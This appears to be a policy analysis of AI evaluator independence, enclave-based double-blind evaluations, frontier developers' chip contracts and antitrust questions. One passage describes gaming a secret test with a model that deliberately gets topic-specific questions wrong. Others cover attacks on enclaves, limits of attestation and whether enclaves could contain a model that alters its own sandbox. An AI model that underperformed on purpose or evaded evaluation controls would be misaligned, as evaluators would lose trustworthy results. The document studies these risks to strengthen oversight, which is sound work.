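A minority stake like this lets a developer support a useful supplier without shutting out the developer's competitors. Anthropic's investment didn't stop OpenAI from trying to buy Goodfire or from hiring it. The stake is too small to give Anthropic control, but Goodfire should still disclose it whenever it publishes a judgement about either company's models. OpenAI would also want its contract to bar Goodfire from sharing OpenAI's secrets with shareholders.

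### Promptfoo and Hugging Face

OpenAI did buy another safety supplier, the red-teaming firm Promptfoo. A competing customer may still be safe running red-teaming software on its own computers and keeping the results there, but letting OpenAI's staff attack the customer's unreleased product would be much riskier. Developers that use Goodfire would have faced the same choice if Goodfire had accepted OpenAI's proposal.

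Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face affects a possible evaluator more directly. The Next Web reported that Nvidia confirmed on 3 September that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open. Anthropic was still discussing an evaluation role with Hugging Face in October, so the purchase apparently hadn't deterred Anthropic.

Keeping Hugging Face's platform open to users wouldn't make its evaluators independent of Nvidia. Nvidia sells the chips that many developers use to train their models, so if a Hugging Face team recommended pausing a training run, its advice could reduce its owner's sales. The team might also learn how much computing Anthropic plans to buy, and from whom. Any contract would need to keep that information from Nvidia's sales staff.

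## Testing a secret model with secret tests on protected hardware

Most of the agreements described so far protect secrets by making people promise not to misuse what they see. A developer and an evaluator can also run a test on a chip that hides each side's secrets from the other. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that two outside organisations had tested one of its Gemini models this way.

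### What each side wants to hide

An evaluator can put secret questions to a commercial model through its API, but the questions then reach the developer's servers in plain text. The evaluator could instead get a copy of the weights and run the model on its own computers, which is easy with open-weight models. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received the weights of the most advanced private models in order to protect its questions. Developers spend very large sums producing those weights and don't want to risk their theft.

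Evaluators have good reasons for secrecy too. A question about a pathogen can reveal a dangerous detail. Even harmless questions lose their value if they enter a model's training data, because the model can then score well from memory. This can happen by accident, and Trask and colleagues cite research that they say found strong evidence of it for about half of 31 models. Developers often promise not to log an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator has no good way to check. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

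### How an enclave keeps both secrets

In a standard computer science puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One solution is a sealed computer running a program that both have read. The program takes in the two balances, prints the name of the richer person and erases everything else. A secure enclave is a practical version of that sealed computer.

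The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. A technician at the cloud company who read the memory would see only scrambled data.

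Encryption doesn't protect the test questions if the program inside the hardware copies them out, so both sides use remote attestation to check which program is running. As the software loads, the system computes a fingerprint of each layer, and the fingerprint changes if anybody alters the code. The chip signs the fingerprints together with a fresh random number from whoever is checking, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. Each side compares the fingerprints with those of the program it approved and sends nothing if they differ.

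The fingerprints are only useful to someone who knows what the approved program does. Ideally, all the software above the chip maker's own layers is open source, and anyone who rebuilds it gets the same fingerprint. The operating system must also have remote login, keyboard and screen disabled, because an administrator who could log in might change the program after the chip had signed the fingerprint.

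But developers don't want to publish the code that runs their models, so Trask and colleagues propose letting them black out the sensitive parts. A tool then confirms that the hidden code uses only operations on an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of the listed operations can send data over a network. The evaluator can black out parts of its marking code in the same way.

### A biology test of 200 questions

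Suppose a government institute has written 200 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology and wants to know how many an unreleased model can answer.

| Step | The institute sees | The developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. They agree on a program | The developer's code with parts blacked out, and a dummy model | The institute's marking code and some dummy questions |
| 2. The chip signs for the program | Fingerprints that match the agreed program | The same fingerprints |
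| 3. Each side sends its secret, encrypted | Its own questions and answer key | Its own weights |
| 4. The enclave runs the test | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5. The result leaves | 124 correct out of 200 | The same total, if they agreed to share it |
| 6. The enclave shuts down and erases its memory | Nothing more | Nothing more |

The cloud company handles only encrypted data, although it can tell when the machine is busy and for how long. Either the institute or the developer rents the enclave. The renter can switch it off but gets no other special powers.

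The developer knows that its model got 124 questions right, but not which ones, so the result is harder to act on than the specific reports AISI sent OpenAI about its biological safeguards. The institute in this case could reveal a few questions to show the developer what was wrong, but it would then have to replace them in future tests.

### The published trials

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working on data its users can't see, ran the first trial in 2024 with AISI and Anthropic. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it as the first practical test of enclaves on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, across two organisations. The following year, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype at the University of Cambridge, which they describe in *Attestable Audits* (2025). Google's trial came in the summer of 2026. Its evaluators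 were AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

| | OpenMined, 2024 | Cambridge, 2025 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Test | Five rows of a biology dataset | 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks | Two private sets of prompts, sizes not published |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 and AMD processor, on Microsoft's cloud | Ordinary processors, on Amazon's cloud | Nvidia H100 and Intel processor, on Google's cloud |
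| Real secrets | None | None | Weights hidden from the evaluators, prompts and replies hidden from Google |
| Time or cost | 28 minutes | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Under 5% slower, according to earlier Nvidia figures |
| Result | No score published | 51.4% on a general-knowledge exam | No score published |

The 2024 trial was a rehearsal of the procedure, with public stand-ins for both the secret model and the secret test. The model was GPT-2, which was already five years old, and the test had five rows, too few to usefully measure a model's knowledge of biology. With everyone on a call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 71 seconds to move the files and compute the result. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a less precise figure of under two hours for the run.

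The Cambridge prototype was slow because it used no GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models. At 500 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, a 200-question test comes to 100,000 tokens. At the speeds Schnabl and colleagues measured, this would take about 15 hours in their enclave and eight minutes on an ordinary GPU. It would cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents, which is about 48 times as much but still little for a small test. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times covers only the switch from a GPU to ordinary processors, and the enclave roughly doubles the cost again.

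Google's trial was the first of the three to protect real secrets. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used prompts about harmful content in its national context. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that only AVERI decrypted and graded the replies in its test, and that it gave Google a confidential report and took no payment.

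In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) call Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite "frontier class". That is generous, because it was the cheapest and fastest model in its family and had been on general release for about a year. It also fitted on one of the 80-gigabyte chips used in the trial. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 of those chips.

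Newer hardware should make larger tests practical. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports negligible slowdown for language models on Nvidia's H200. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims up to 98% of normal speed on its Blackwell chips, with protection across up to eight of them, but these are the vendor's figures for its own product. No developer has announced a trial on its current flagship model.

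### How much trust remains

Google's trial required more trust in Google than "double-blind" suggests. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect everything, because some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary and removing it would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the exact operating system, although its source code was open and someone outside Google had validated the build process. Trask and colleagues deserve credit for disclosing all of this, since half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

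There is no sign that Google looked at the prompts. The set-up probably gave good protection against accidental leaks into training data, which was the main worry, but it would give less assurance against a developer determined to cheat. The 2024 trial was better designed in this respect because Microsoft and Nvidia, which were not parties to the test, did the verification. A future evaluator could ask for a cloud company with no stake in the model, and could itself verify the chip's report.

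Everyone still has to trust the chip maker. If its certification keys leaked, or it secretly worked with the cloud company, the guarantee would fail. Its lowest layers of software are also closed-source, so nobody else can rebuild them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' chips, so that a sceptic can choose which result to believe. But this puts the secrets in more places, and one broken enclave would expose them.

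Researchers have found several kinds of attack on enclaves. Some require physical access to the machine, while others infer secrets from side effects such as timing, or cause faults in the hardware. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) points out that a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key. An evaluator can refuse chips with outdated security software, but that only protects against flaws somebody has found and fixed.

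That article describes Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that keeps a model's weights encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets the developer's conditions. The developer can withdraw permission later. OPAQUE, the company behind the standard, says it has run the exchange on real hardware, but the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key.

Results can leak secrets even if the hardware works perfectly. A dishonest developer could submit a model that deliberately gets a certain number of questions wrong whenever it sees a particular topic, then infer from the score whether the test covers that topic. For the biology test, a total between 0 and 200 carries less than eight bits of information, about as much as one typed character. A list of right and wrong answers would carry 200 bits, or 25 characters, and the full text of the replies would reveal most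 of the questions. The institute can limit the leak by releasing only the total and refusing repeat runs. The developer risks distillation if the evaluator receives many replies.

### Is it the model that customers get?

Attestation shows which model was tested. The developer could still submit a cautious version and sell a different one, or submit the model it sells and change it a week later.

Schnabl and colleagues propose a way to close this gap. After the test, the enclave publishes a signed record containing a fingerprint of the model and its score. The model that customers use also runs in an enclave, which checks its fingerprint against the record and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and its score. For the biology test, a customer could confirm that the model answering them was the one that got 124 questions right.

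This works only if developers serve their customers from enclaves, which is becoming more plausible. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November it was testing "private inference", in which a customer's prompt travels encrypted to a protected machine. Anthropic has published a white paper on the idea. Systems like these can publish fingerprints of their code and keep public logs of what ran on a given day. Adding test results to the logs would be a further step.

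Any change to the model changes its fingerprint, even if the change has no effect on safety. Developers would have to repeat the test after every update, or persuade customers that an old score still applied. The Cambridge design also allows a developer to test a compressed copy and sell the full model. A signed record shows that the copy was made from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In the paper's results, the compressed Llama scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge exam and the full version scored 58.9%, partly because the two runs allowed different lengths of text.

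### Red-teaming inside an enclave

Enclaves suit fixed tests better than red-teaming, because red-teamers change their approach after almost every reply and can't ask both sides to approve new code each time. The two sides could approve a chat program once and let the red-teamer type anything into it. That would keep the prompts private, but the developer couldn't see what the tester was doing with a model whose refusals might be switched off. Anthropic now insists on live monitoring. An approved monitor inside the enclave could end a dangerous run without showing the developer any questions, though both sides would have to trust it to recognise dangerous runs.

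Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make tests of advanced hacking models safer, because a model that altered its own sandbox would change the fingerprint and halt the machine. This seems doubtful, because they also warn that an administrator with a login could change the code after the chip had signed its fingerprint, and NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time check at start-up. Running the enclave without a network connection would contain a model better than relying on the fingerprint.

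Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay these tests more than computing does. Charnock and colleagues add that all the parties still have to be online at the same time. Participants in the 2024 trial wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. NIST is working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides' secrets, and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

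### The locked room

A developer can avoid most of this trouble by inviting the evaluator to its offices, as OpenAI did when it gave METR and Redwood devices that never left the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Other industries also use escorts, background checks and accounts that expire automatically, and none of these measures needs new technology.

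A locked room protects the developer's secrets much better than the evaluator's. If the institute typed its 200 questions into a laptop that the developer owned and managed, the developer could record every one, and the institute would again have to rely on the developer's promise not to.

But an enclave returns only the result that both sides agreed on beforehand, while investigators working in person can follow a lead. METR's investigators worked out from OpenAI's logs how the agents had organised themselves, and nobody could have written and approved a program in advance to find that. An evaluator with access to both methods could read records and interview staff in the developer's offices, and keep the enclave for a fixed set of questions that it wants to reuse on the next model.

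## Using another company's chips: Anthropic and Google, Nvidia and Groq

Google ran its double-blind trial on an Nvidia chip, although it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. It rents TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. Anthropic has signed up for roughly $400 billion of TPU capacity. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a smaller chip company, and hired Groq's founder without buying the company.

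### Why developers rent from competitors

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have the money and credit history to buy chips and build data centres. Younger developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* explains. They also have to order computing capacity long before they know how many customers they will have. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

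Such orders can be badly wrong. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80 times, Amodei said in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had to limit how much customers could use Claude. Short-term rentals can fill such a gap, but they typically cost more for the same computing.

Google has several reasons to supply a competitor. It earns rent, and because it owns part of Anthropic, it also gains if Claude does well. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory* points out that a big customer also helps Google present TPUs as a credible alternative to Nvidia's chips for training the largest models. By July 2026 Google had guaranteed up to $44 billion of other companies' lease payments on data centres it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion the previous September.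 *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes these guarantees as how Google sells TPUs.

### The TPU agreements

In Anthropic's first large deals with its suppliers, Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in the company, which then spent much of the money on their cloud services.

The deals became much bigger in October 2025. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* announced access to up to one million TPUs, worth "tens of billions of dollars". Google Cloud (2025) said Anthropic would use the chips to train Claude and run it for customers. The companies expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. Data-centre capacity is usually measured in electrical power, because power limits how many chips a site can run.

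In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a further agreement with Google and Broadcom, which helps turn Google's TPU designs into finished chips. Anthropic gave the size only as "multiple gigawatts" from 2027, but a Broadcom securities filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* gave it as about 3.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom expands Anthropic deal to 3.5GW of Google TPU capacity from 2027* reports that this is in addition to the 2026 capacity, and that Anthropic's use of it depends on its continued commercial performance.

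Anthropic disclosed the prices in October, when it filed to sell shares to the public. It owes Broadcom about $161.2 billion in rent under five-year equipment leases, and will pay Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033. Google and other TPU providers are due to deliver more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, for an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic can leave the Broadcom leases only if there is a default. It can leave the Google contract only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, and it must pay Google the minimum whether or not it uses the chips.

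Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments to all suppliers had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, with some running until 2045. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, about four times Anthropic's rate of spending on computing in the first half of 2026.

### How far Anthropic depends on each supplier

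Anthropic also rents or buys computing capacity from at least six other companies. Amazon supplies capacity including its own Trainium chips. SpaceX, Microsoft and the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda supply Nvidia GPUs. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, will provide up to two gigawatts under a deal reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

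Anthropic's filing doesn't break down its capacity by supplier, so the shares below are based on announced gigawatts and contract values. The first column uses 4.5 gigawatts for TPUs, the "up to 5" given in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* for Amazon, 2 for AMD, and the 0.3 first announced by SpaceX. The second uses the nine deals that Tom's Hardware lists, with the midpoint of the range for the later TPUs. The third spreads the value of the five largest deals with stated amounts over their terms, but uses the full monthly rate for SpaceX.

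| Source of capacity | Share of announced gigawatts | Share of total contract value | Share of yearly cost, five largest deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-designed TPUs | 38% | 52% | 47% |
| Amazon | 42% | 14% | 11% |
| SpaceX | 3% | 15% | 36% |
| AMD | 17% | 3% | Not counted |
| Microsoft | Not counted | 6% | 7% |
| Nscale and Lambda | Not counted | 11% | Not counted |

Gigawatt figures are the least reliable of the three and give little idea of how much a developer has firmly agreed to buy. Amazon's five gigawatts are a maximum, while the $110 billion that Anthropic owes Amazon over ten years is a minimum. The SpaceX figure covers one data centre and omits everything Anthropic has since added.

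TPUs account for about half of the spending, whether measured in total or by year. Only about 14% of the total is in Anthropic's direct contract with Google, because much of the rest goes through Broadcom. But every TPU depends on Google's designs and software, whichever company sells it, so Google's position is much stronger than its own contract suggests.

The suppliers also share a weakness. Anthropic warned investors that it depends on advanced chip manufacturing in Taiwan, particularly by TSMC, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. TSMC makes chips for Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, so having four chip designers to choose from wouldn't help much if an earthquake or a blockade stopped its factories.

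### What it costs to change chips

Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, led the effort to spread its work beyond Nvidia, which gives the company more options when capacity is short. But engineers tune the small programs that do a model's arithmetic to a particular chip's memory and number formats. A program tuned for an Nvidia GPU won't run on a TPU, so they have to write another version and check that Claude still gives equivalent answers.

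The engineering cost isn't public, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude worse for some customers in August and September 2025. A wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. Another fault came from the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the TPU. Parts of the same calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and could produce different results for which word was most likely to come next. Sometimes the program dropped the most likely word.

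Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline that users were complaining about. An outside evaluator who tests Claude on one kind of chip may also miss a fault that affects customers on another, even though the weights are identical. Signed records that link a test to a model, like those the Cambridge group proposed, would need to cover the software and the chip as well as the weights.

The contracts also make it expensive to switch suppliers. Suppose Anthropic owes Google at least $1 billion for a year of TPU time and another supplier offers the same computing for $700 million. If Anthropic moves the work, it pays $1.7 billion, because it still owes Google that $1 billion. The other supplier would have to offer something Anthropic couldn't do on TPUs, or wait until Anthropic needed extra capacity. Amazon's contract works much the same way. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that if Anthropic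 spends less than it promised, it has to pay the difference.

### Renting from SpaceX

In May 2026, SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models, agreed to provide Anthropic with the entire capacity of its Colossus 1 data centre. The site has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power. Grok's developers kept Colossus 2, a newer site.

SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 partly because it had built the site with several generations of Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that this mix made it poorly suited to training Grok. In training, thousands of chips must exchange results at every step, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Answering customers' questions is easier to divide up because each group of chips can handle separate questions.

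The arrangement soon grew beyond a spare data centre to cover both Colossus sites, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion. By October, Anthropic's filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, showed that it had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December.

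At that rate SpaceX receives more per year than any other company in the table's third column, but it also has the weakest commitment of any supplier. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX wanted the chips back for Grok, Anthropic would have three months to replace capacity of a kind that it normally orders more than a year ahead. The loss of about $37 billion a year in rent is a strong reason for SpaceX not to cancel, but Musk might accept it if he thought the chips could put Grok ahead of its competitors.

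Musk said he was willing to supply a rival because nobody at Anthropic had "set off my evil detector", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's SpaceX has rented out access to its supercomputer's 220,000 Nvidia GPUs*. That reason at least concerns safety, but it rests on his impression of some people he met, and he can change his mind. A contract could instead have made the supply depend on something outsiders could check, such as an evaluator's report.

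### What a supplier can see and switch off

After Anthropic's share sale, Google owns 13.7% of the company and Amazon 14.7%. Figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* imply that Google's stake was worth about $150 billion at the final price of $83 a share. Google's stake came from loans that converted into shares and from new shares it bought alongside the public sale. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion to buying those new shares, and that Broadcom, AMD, Microsoft and TSMC's investment arm also took part.

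Google's shares in Anthropic are Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this class is held mainly by strategic business partners and has no voting rights except where the law requires them. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board and no right to send an observer.

Suppliers can still put pressure on Anthropic through their commercial dealings with it. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that they rent it chips, resell its models and sell AI of their own. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic warns investors that these companies could favour their own models in pricing, prominence or access to computing capacity. Doing so would hurt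 Google's own investment, but that $150 billion stake is only about 4% of its parent company's market value. If Gemini and Claude were competing for the same large market, Google might well prefer to win it outright with Gemini.

Cloud companies can also learn about their customers. Google can see how many TPUs Anthropic is using and when, which may be enough to guess that a large training run has started. An operator with physical control of the machines could in principle read a model's weights from memory, unless hardware such as a secure enclave prevents it. Contracts normally forbid this and security controls restrict it, and a cloud company caught doing it would lose far more than it gained. Ordinary business information is the more realistic worry. An equity partner that also runs the data centres may receive a developer's forecasts and technical requirements long before its own AI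 team could otherwise have learned of them.

Any of these suppliers could physically switch off its machines within minutes, but its legal right to do so is harder to judge. Most of the known terms cover when Anthropic may leave. Only the SpaceX contract and part of the Lambda contract are known to let the supplier end the deal without a breach by Anthropic. No published term lets a supplier cut off a model because it is dangerous, or requires Anthropic to tell its suppliers about a dangerous model.

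### Nvidia's licence of Groq's technology

Groq designs chips for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, previously worked on Google's first TPU. An ordinary GPU keeps a model's weights in separate memory and fetches them again for each word the model generates, which causes much of the delay. Groq stores the weights in fast memory on the processor.

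This makes replies very quick, but the fast memory is small. Groq's first chip held about 230 megabytes. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights needs 70,000 megabytes, so it would take at least 305 of those chips but fit on a single 80-gigabyte Nvidia GPU. Groq's approach therefore suits customers who will pay for speed, and Nvidia didn't have a chip built that way.

Groq announced on 24 December 2025 that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. Ross, Sunny Madra (Groq's president) and other staff would join Nvidia to develop it. Groq would remain an independent company under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and would keep running GroqCloud, through which customers rent its chips. Groq gave no price, but w.media's *Nvidia licenses Groq’s tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal* (2026) puts the value at $20 billion, nearly three times the $6.9 billion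 at which investors had valued the whole company three months earlier.

Accounts differed from the first day on whether Nvidia had bought Groq. According to The American Bazaar, CNBC reported an acquisition, while Groq described only a licence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote to his staff that the company was hiring people and licensing Groq's technology but was "not acquiring Groq as a company". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, wrote that a non-exclusive licence might keep "the fiction of competition alive" while Groq's leaders and presumably its engineers moved to Nvidia.

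Huang is right in a narrow sense, because Groq still exists, still owns its patents and can license them to Nvidia's competitors. But a competitor would get the designs without most of the people who know how to improve them. Press reports in December 2025 said that about 90% of Groq's employees were expected to move to Nvidia, and that shareholders would be paid as if the company were worth $20 billion. The deal looks much as if Groq sold its chip business and kept its cloud service. Goodfire, by contrast, continued to employ the researchers it placed inside OpenAI.

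Making the Groq licence non-exclusive probably helped Nvidia legally. Under American merger rules, companies must notify the government before large purchases of shares or assets, and an exclusive licence can count as an asset. A non-exclusive licence generally doesn't, and neither does hiring someone, so Nvidia could get much of what it wanted from Groq without the wait that a formal purchase would have required.

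### How competition authorities have judged these deals

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received rights to a share of revenue or equity, some consultation rights, and promises that the developers would spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff were concerned that other developers might find it harder to get computing power and engineers, that OpenAI and Anthropic might find it harder to switch suppliers, and that the cloud companies might gain sensitive technical and business information.

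The report described risks and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Its concern about switching now looks well founded, because Anthropic owes its main suppliers minimum payments for seven to ten years. Developers have fared better on computing power than the staff feared. Anthropic has been able to make several suppliers compete for its business, though it has reserved so many chips that smaller companies may have more trouble finding them.

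The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a deal only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another and the deal meets a size threshold.

| Deal | CMA's decision |
|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, September 2024 | A merger, but not one likely to harm competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | Outside its powers, because Anthropic's British business was too small |
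| Google and Anthropic, November 2024 | Outside its powers, because Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | Outside its powers, because Microsoft's influence had not increased to control |

The CMA's decision on Inflection is the most relevant to Groq. Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team, including Mustafa Suleyman, and taken a non-exclusive licence to its technology, while Inflection carried on as a separate company. The CMA still treated the team and its know-how as a business that had changed hands, so calling a deal a licence doesn't protect it from review in Britain. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Groq was also a small competitor, but Nvidia has a far stronger position in AI chips than Microsoft had in chatbots, so a regulator could reasonably decide differently.

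The reason for clearing Amazon is also out of date. The size test in 2024 was £70 million of British turnover, which Parliament has since raised to £100 million. Anthropic's worldwide sales were $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would fall below the threshold only if British customers accounted for well under 1% of them. The finding on Google rested on influence, and non-voting shares still point towards the same result. It is harder to judge whether the contract amounts to influence now that it has grown much larger, with $114.5 billion of unavoidable payments.

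American officials tried a more forceful approach in November 2024, when the Justice Department, as part of its case against Google's monopoly in search, asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that losing Google's investment would harm it. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked only for advance notice of future investments. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look at whether companies were avoiding merger review through deals that combine hiring with a licence.

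All of these authorities were assessing competition. A merger between a chip supplier and a developer could do no harm to competition and still leave the public with less information about safety, and none of the tests above would detect that loss.

### Computing power for safety work

No published term in Anthropic's chip contracts reserves capacity for safety. Anthropic mentioned testing and alignment research among the uses for the TPUs it ordered in October 2025, but gave no amount. Outsiders can't work out the amount from its accounts either, because Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". About two-thirds of its $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, a figure that includes safety work but doesn't separate it out.

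A reservation of computing power would achieve little unless somebody could enforce it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. OpenAI had made the promise to the public and its own staff, neither of whom had a contract they could enforce.

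The chip contracts may even make it more expensive to pause training and research for safety. Anthropic's $70.7 billion of payments for the coming year come to about $1.4 billion a week. If the company stopped all training and research, as Amodei's essay suggests the industry might one day need to, roughly $0.9 billion a week of that computing would sit idle, assuming the same split between this work and serving customers as in early 2026. In practice the loss would be smaller, because Anthropic could turn many of the chips over to customers, who it says want more computing than it has. But that works only while demand lasts, and Anthropic also warns that slower growth could leave it struggling to meet its fixed costs.

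Outside researchers get far less computing. The Alignment Project, a fund that AISI launched in July 2025, offers grants of up to £1 million, plus a total of up to £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits. In early 2026, Anthropic took a little over three hours to spend £5 million on computing. OpenAI covered even less for METR's Hugging Face investigation, about $400,000 of computing.

A developer and its suppliers could easily do more. One per cent of Anthropic's payments for the coming year would be about $700 million, around eight times AISI's annual budget. Most safety researchers couldn't use that much, because there are only a few hundred full-time outside testers. They also need models to run on the chips. With a large grant of TPU time, a university group could retrain open-weight models and study their internals, but it could do the same with Claude only if Anthropic also gave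 it access to the weights.

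## The antitrust suit over slowing AI, and what rivals may agree on

Merger review covers deals that give one company influence over another. American antitrust law also limits what rivals may agree on, and developers are still rivals when they test each other's models or warn each other about a flaw. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, a group of customers sued four developers over their leaders' response to his call.

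### The complaint

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (the AI business of Musk's SpaceX) in a federal court in Northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs are from Florida and California. They seek to represent all paid subscribers to those services in the country in a class action.

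The plaintiffs allege that the companies reached their agreement largely on 12 September, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. That day, Amodei published his essay, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July, when the leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

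The plaintiffs claim that subscribers will get less for their money if AI improves more slowly than it would have under competition. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

The plaintiffs accept that AI development may need to slow, but they want each company to take responsibility for its own pace. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private deals between profit-making companies control its safety. The plaintiffs call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust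 laws* (2026). This is a small concession, because American law generally protects companies that lobby together.

A developer can slow down alone. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, recounts that OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on the next Astra model after the Hugging Face breach. But a company that stops for long may lose its customers to a rival that carries on, and the public would then be no safer. The July statement, which the plaintiffs use as evidence of a conspiracy, makes this point, and it is also the companies' best argument for acting together.

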